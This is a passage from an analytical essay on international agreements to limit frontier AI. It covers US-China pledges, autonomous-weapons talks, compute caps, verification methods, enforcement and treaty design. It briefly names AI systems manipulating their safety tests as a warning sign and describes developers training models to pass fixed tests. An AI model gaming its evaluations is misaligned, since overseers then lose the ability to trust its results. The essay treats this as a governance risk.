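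After the presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying both "any military decisions" and "major military actions". The second phrase could leave out most uses of autonomous weapons. Bessent did not say how either side would check compliance. At the same summit, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

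The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI governance in 2025, but neither can bind a government. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 members, opened a binding AI treaty for signature in 2024, which China has not signed. The treaty commits parties to keep AI consistent with human rights and democracy. It largely exempts national security and defence, lets each party decide how to deal with private companies, and does not limit how powerful a system may be.

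Proposals to limit advanced AI go much further. One would have the United States and China lead a coalition that caps the computation used to train a model, tracks AI chips and bans research towards superintelligence. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes a similar cap, in an agreement signed by China and the members of NATO. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) instead proposes that governments agree in advance which warning signs would require developers to slow down or pause.

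### Two more years on autonomous weapons

Governments have spent more than a decade discussing autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human approving each strike. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*).

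The parties held a review conference in Geneva in November 2026. Government experts had already agreed on elements of a possible instrument but not on whether it should be binding (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026). Most countries wanted a binding treaty, while the United States and Russia opposed one. According to the conference president, the final mandate says "develop" because some delegations objected to the word "negotiate" (Yeni Şafak, *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). Over the next two years, the experts will draft an instrument and recommend whether to make it binding.

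A month earlier, 163 states had backed a UN resolution calling for negotiations, Anews reports. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said a binding treaty was still possible, but the Secretary-General had wanted one finished by the end of 2026.

The consensus rule kept such a large majority from starting negotiations. The majority could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as other governments did to ban landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. But the United States, Russia and China all stayed out of both treaties, so changing the forum would probably not bind the states that matter most here. The talks are direct evidence that these powers resist binding limits on weapons they want, but weaker evidence about limits on systems that might escape everyone's control, which neither the United States nor China has reason to want.

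### Can outsiders tell what an AI system is for?

Almost every technology has both military and civilian uses, yet states have limited some of them. In 2023, two political scientists proposed that whether states can do this depends largely on two features of the technology. The first is how easily outsiders can tell military use from civilian use. If they can't, they need more intrusive inspections. The second is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. If it is in wide use, inspectors will see secrets that have nothing to do with the agreement. The researchers applied this theory to 24 technologies.

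| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to recognise | Long-range missiles: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: states limit inspections but can manage with less information |
| Military use hard to recognise | Nuclear technology: states need intrusive inspections but can tolerate them | Drones, cyber weapons and space weapons: almost no agreements |

AI as a whole belongs with cyber weapons in the theory's "dead zone", but its components differ. Inspectors can count advanced chips, even though the chips look the same whether they train a chatbot or a targeting system. The satellites that Miotti mentions can find a large data centre but cannot show what it is computing. The same data centre may serve hospitals, banks and the armed forces, so an inspector with full access could learn far more than the agreement requires.

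An agreement could control chips and data centres much more easily than trained models or algorithms. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, can copy them. Algorithms are even harder to control because researchers carry them in their heads.

A cap on training also avoids part of the problem, because it applies to every model above a certain size, whatever its purpose. Inspectors would have to tell a large training run from other work on the same chips, but not guess what a government meant to do with the resulting model. But the cap would also block models intended for medicine or business.

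The dead zone may also be less of an obstacle to agreement than it appears. Governments have valued drones and cyber weapons highly, so they might have refused limits on them even if inspection had been easy. The theory excludes such political motives by design.

Those motives are a problem for AI too. If one country slows down and the other doesn't, the first may lose an important strategic advantage. A government that feared losing control of its own systems would have some reason to slow down anyway, much as rich countries had reason to cut CFCs even if others didn't. But experts and governments disagree about how large the danger is and how soon it might come. An AI agreement would therefore face both conflicting interests and poor understanding of the problem, the combination that had the worst results among the regimes that Miles and colleagues compared.

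### What inspectors could check, and when

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) say inspectors would have to check that a country's declarations about its large data centres are true and that it has no undeclared ones. They think states could eventually do this with six largely independent methods: security features inside chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary spying. They consider only activities that use thousands of advanced chips for months.

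In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) estimated when some of these tools could be ready, assuming strong political support and a government trying hard to cheat. The table combines their findings with those of Baker and colleagues.

| Method | When it could start | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips and install cameras | At once, if countries admit them | Smuggled chips and unknown sites |
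| Whistleblowers and interviews | Soon | A small, loyal group of accomplices |
| Secure processors added to existing chips | One version needs up to two years of design and testing, then installation | Tampering |
| Chips that report their own location | Once chips are better protected | Theft of a chip's secret key |
| Inspectors re-run samples of declared work | Once both sides trust a data centre to do it in | Code and data that disguise the real work |

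Baker and colleagues expect that a cheating state could get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress, and they give no date for that. Scher and Thiergart say most of their methods need years of research, but that physical access can often substitute for missing technology. On these estimates, an agreement signed in 2027 would have to depend mainly on inspectors, informants and spies, which states also relied on in older treaties, with mixed results.

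Inspectors might rule out a secret training run by accounting for how a data centre's chips were used. Suppose a centre has 10,000 chips, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours over 30 days. If inspectors can account for 7 million, the remaining 200,000 are too few for a banned run that needs 5 million. But 25 centres with the same gap would together have 5 million unexplained chip-hours. Developers are getting better at training a single model across several sites, so inspectors might have to watch fairly small sites too. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting how fast data can move between groups of chips. The chips could still run models for users but would be inefficient at training a model together.

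Better algorithms would be harder to counter. Suppose they cut the computation needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. A model that needs nine units today would need three next year and one the year after. A cap set at three units would block the model now but allow it in a year, even if everyone complied. To go on blocking it, members would have to keep lowering the cap, and each reduction would bring more data centres under inspection, including smaller ones.

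Inspection also creates a risk of theft, since a copied model could be worth billions of dollars. Many of the proposed devices would let inspectors confirm a claim without seeing the model, data or code, which could make states more willing to accept inspection. But a government would have to trust that its rival had not rigged the device to extract secrets.

### What could punish Washington or Beijing?

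A penalty deters cheating only if it outweighs the gain, and a lead in AI might be worth a great deal. Finke estimates that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If American developers stood still while China secretly continued at its usual pace, China would catch up in about seven months, and later sanctions could not take away what it had learned. Late detection would therefore be much more serious than under a treaty on fishing or tariffs.

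Finke assumes that little besides concern for its reputation would make a great power comply with an agreement. Even that incentive depends on countries continuing to profit from trade with one another, which Finke considers uncertain if some have advanced AI and others don't.

The United States and its allies could withhold advanced chips and the machines that make them, but the United States is already using much of this leverage. On 16 November it restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and the Chinese government objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent says that the H200, a second-tier chip, is the best China may buy from Nvidia, and that China has ordered few while it develops its own. A threat to cut off chips is weaker against a country that already cannot buy the best ones. The United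 States could instead offer to relax the restrictions in return for compliance and restore them after a violation.

China would have fewer ways to punish the United States. It could restrict exports of rare earths, the metals used in many electronic products, as it did in 2025. Otherwise its main threat would be to resume AI development, which might deter the United States only if China were close behind. The United States, as the stronger side, would therefore have more freedom to cheat.

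Some proposals would give each country digital keys that could shut down the other's AI chips. This would be a much stronger penalty than the IAEA or any other inspectorate has had. It would also require each government to give a rival an off switch for part of its economy, and Finke does not assume that states would agree to that.

### Who would have the right to decide?

An agreement between a few advanced countries could also lose legitimacy. Other countries might feel that the leaders were barring them from capabilities the leaders already had, a complaint that states without nuclear weapons have long made about the NPT. China could object to a cap that preserved an American lead, as the Soviet Union objected to the Baruch Plan.

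Deciding when to relax the cap would cause more disputes. Finke considers letting a council of experts decide when AI has become safe enough, but expects governments to disagree with the council about which dangers matter. One government might worry most about unemployment and another about losing control. A ruling that blocked a promising technology for years would probably make the council as unpopular with some governments as the WTO's judges were with the US government. Finke would therefore let the council propose conditions and leave the decision to governments.

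### A few companies with most of the knowledge

The companies an agreement restrained would also know the most about the systems it covered. They run the largest models, employ many of the people who can test them, and understand what a proposed limit would cost. Any international body would need their help, so the risk of capture is serious. Baker and colleagues cite reporting that technology lobbyists helped reverse US congressional support for strict safety rules by arguing that the rules would give China an advantage.

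Companies would have a strong incentive to influence the decision to lift a cap. Finke expects them to try to meet the stated condition whether or not doing so makes AI safer. For example, if regulators required a model to pass a fixed set of safety tests, a developer could train it to pass those tests, much as cigarette makers put holes in filters to meet tar limits. Companies might also spend the time under the cap preparing to expand as soon as it was lifted. Others might benefit from keeping the cap in place too long, because it would stop competitors from catching up.

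Companies that ask for limits also draw suspicion. Wagman found senior developers' safety concerns genuine but thought it fair to ask whether those concerns also served their companies' interests. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies. This would help only if the companies could not choose or dismiss the evaluators.

Competition between companies could provide some protection, as it did in the dispute over Microsoft's document format. AI companies disagree about openness and how fast to proceed, so some would have reason to report a rival. But they might all prefer a cap set above what they already plan to do. A regulator could guard against that by hiring its own testers and publishing its methods.

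### Rules to avoid

Negotiators could do more about poor design than about any other cause of failure. Several rules that caused trouble in earlier regimes could easily reappear in an AI agreement.

| Rule | Where it caused trouble | How it could return |
|---|---|---|
| Ban first, inspect later | Biological Weapons Convention | Leaders promise restraint and leave verification to later talks |
| The accused can veto action | Security Council, on chemical weapons | The United States and China both sit on the body that judges violations |
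| One member can block appointments | WTO appeals court | A government refuses to approve inspectors or experts |
| Members can exempt themselves | Fisheries and whaling | A country objects when a lower cap affects its own projects |
| The limit measures the wrong thing | Blue whale units | The cap counts computation while algorithms improve |
| The penalty waits for the next agreement | Kyoto Protocol | A violator loses future computing allowances, then leaves |

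The US–China promise on military decisions has no checks, so it already resembles the first of these failures. The two sides could still add checks later, but the biological weapons ban suggests that this is difficult once governments have accepted a promise without them.

Governments might all refuse to sign an agreement that avoids every bad rule, and they will also want a way out. Finke surveyed the exit terms of eight sets of arms control and environmental agreements and found that none specifies exactly when the whole agreement will have served its purpose and should end. Finke would allow withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, because the fastest construction of a leading data centre has taken about that long. This notice would give the other members time to respond if an outsider started to catch up.

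Finke's proposed agreement has a weakness of this kind. It would last five years, after which the members would have to agree on conditions for relaxing the cap, extend the agreement by two years, or end it. If all of them must agree to continue, a single government that wants to resume development only has to wait five years and then refuse. Finke suggests that the consent of some members could be enough. That would remove the veto but might not keep a great power in the agreement.

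### Does history tell us anything about AI?

Some critics think nuclear history is a poor guide to AI. Besides the differences that Fujimoto and Benz accept, these critics point out that AI has uses throughout the economy and that experts disagree about its dangers. These are objections to copying nuclear institutions, but they also count against using nuclear failures to show that an AI agreement would fail.

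*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history and defends the practice. Its main finding is that writers use the comparison in ways that do not require AI and nuclear technology to be alike. The comparison gives them concepts for describing rivalry, shows them policies that might not work, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Differences between the technologies can also be useful. For example, if nuclear inspectors succeeded because they could measure uranium, an AI regime has to find something else to measure.

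Hatz's defence is persuasive when comparisons are used to generate ideas, but less so when they are used to predict whether an agreement would succeed. A prediction does depend on how similar the cases are, so it changes with the comparison chosen.

| Cases compared with AI | What happened | What it suggests for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Widely used technologies whose military use is hard to recognise | Almost no arms control agreements | No deal |
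| Treaties outside trade and finance | No measurable effect on average | A deal that changes little |
| Weak regimes on divisive, poorly understood problems | About an 11% chance of significantly better behaviour | Probable failure |
| Strong regimes on well-understood problems without much conflict | About a 95% chance | Probable success |
| The Non-Proliferation Treaty | Few members sought a bomb | Most members comply, but not all |
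| Major international organisations | About 10% died | The organisation survives, whatever it achieves |

The first of these forecasts is about reaching an agreement, the next four are about what members do, and the last is about whether an organisation survives. The 11% and 95% figures describe extremes, and governments could move AI away from the worse extreme by learning more about the danger and building up teams of inspectors.

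Every comparison depends on an assumption about AI. Skeptics who compare AI to cyber weapons assume that software is the important part, while advocates who compare it to nuclear material assume that chips will remain essential, scarce and easy to track. Which comparison is better depends on whether small groups of chips will soon be able to train dangerous models, and we cannot learn that from the history of treaties.

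### Skeptics and advocates answer each other

Wagman accepts the skeptics' claims that the United States and China will not trust each other and that perfect verification is impossible. The aim should be to make cheating visible enough, and its consequences serious enough, that both prefer to comply. The proposed warning signs include sudden increases in computing power, attempts by AI systems to manipulate their tests, and rapid growth in how much AI research the systems do by themselves.

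A skeptic can reply that most of these signs appear inside a company, where a rival government cannot see them. Outsiders might notice a surge in computing power, but they would have to rely on developers or inspectors for evidence that a model had manipulated a test. Each side would also have reason to deny that its own systems had reached the agreed limit. But AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors who could question staff and examine equipment would make secret training runs extremely difficult. That shifts the dispute from technology to whether governments would admit the inspectors, and access was also a problem for the Baruch Plan.

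Others doubt that the United States needs an agreement. The newsletter mtslive, in *America First*, suggests that only the United States can produce a leading model, and asks whether it could slow AI development alone. Scher and Thiergart concede that domestic regulation might be enough for a while if export controls and strong security preserved the American lead. But if that lead is seven months, a much longer pause would let China catch up unless the controls also slowed China's progress. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) adds that Chinese researchers may make the next advances in testing and safety, and that both countries would benefit from sharing them.

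Cooperation on safety could help a rival. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) supports weighing this risk before sharing research. For instance, a method for testing whether a model can plan a cyberattack might also help someone improve the attack. This is a reason to choose shared tests carefully, but it does not apply to an incident hotline, which could reveal much less.

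Skeptics have the stronger case on what governments will accept now. Trump rejects global rules, and governments at the autonomous weapons talks could not even agree to negotiate. Advocates reply that a serious accident could change this quickly, just as the Cuban missile crisis made some nuclear agreements easier to reach. The verification studies give advocates a practical reason to begin before an accident, because many of the tools would take years to build.
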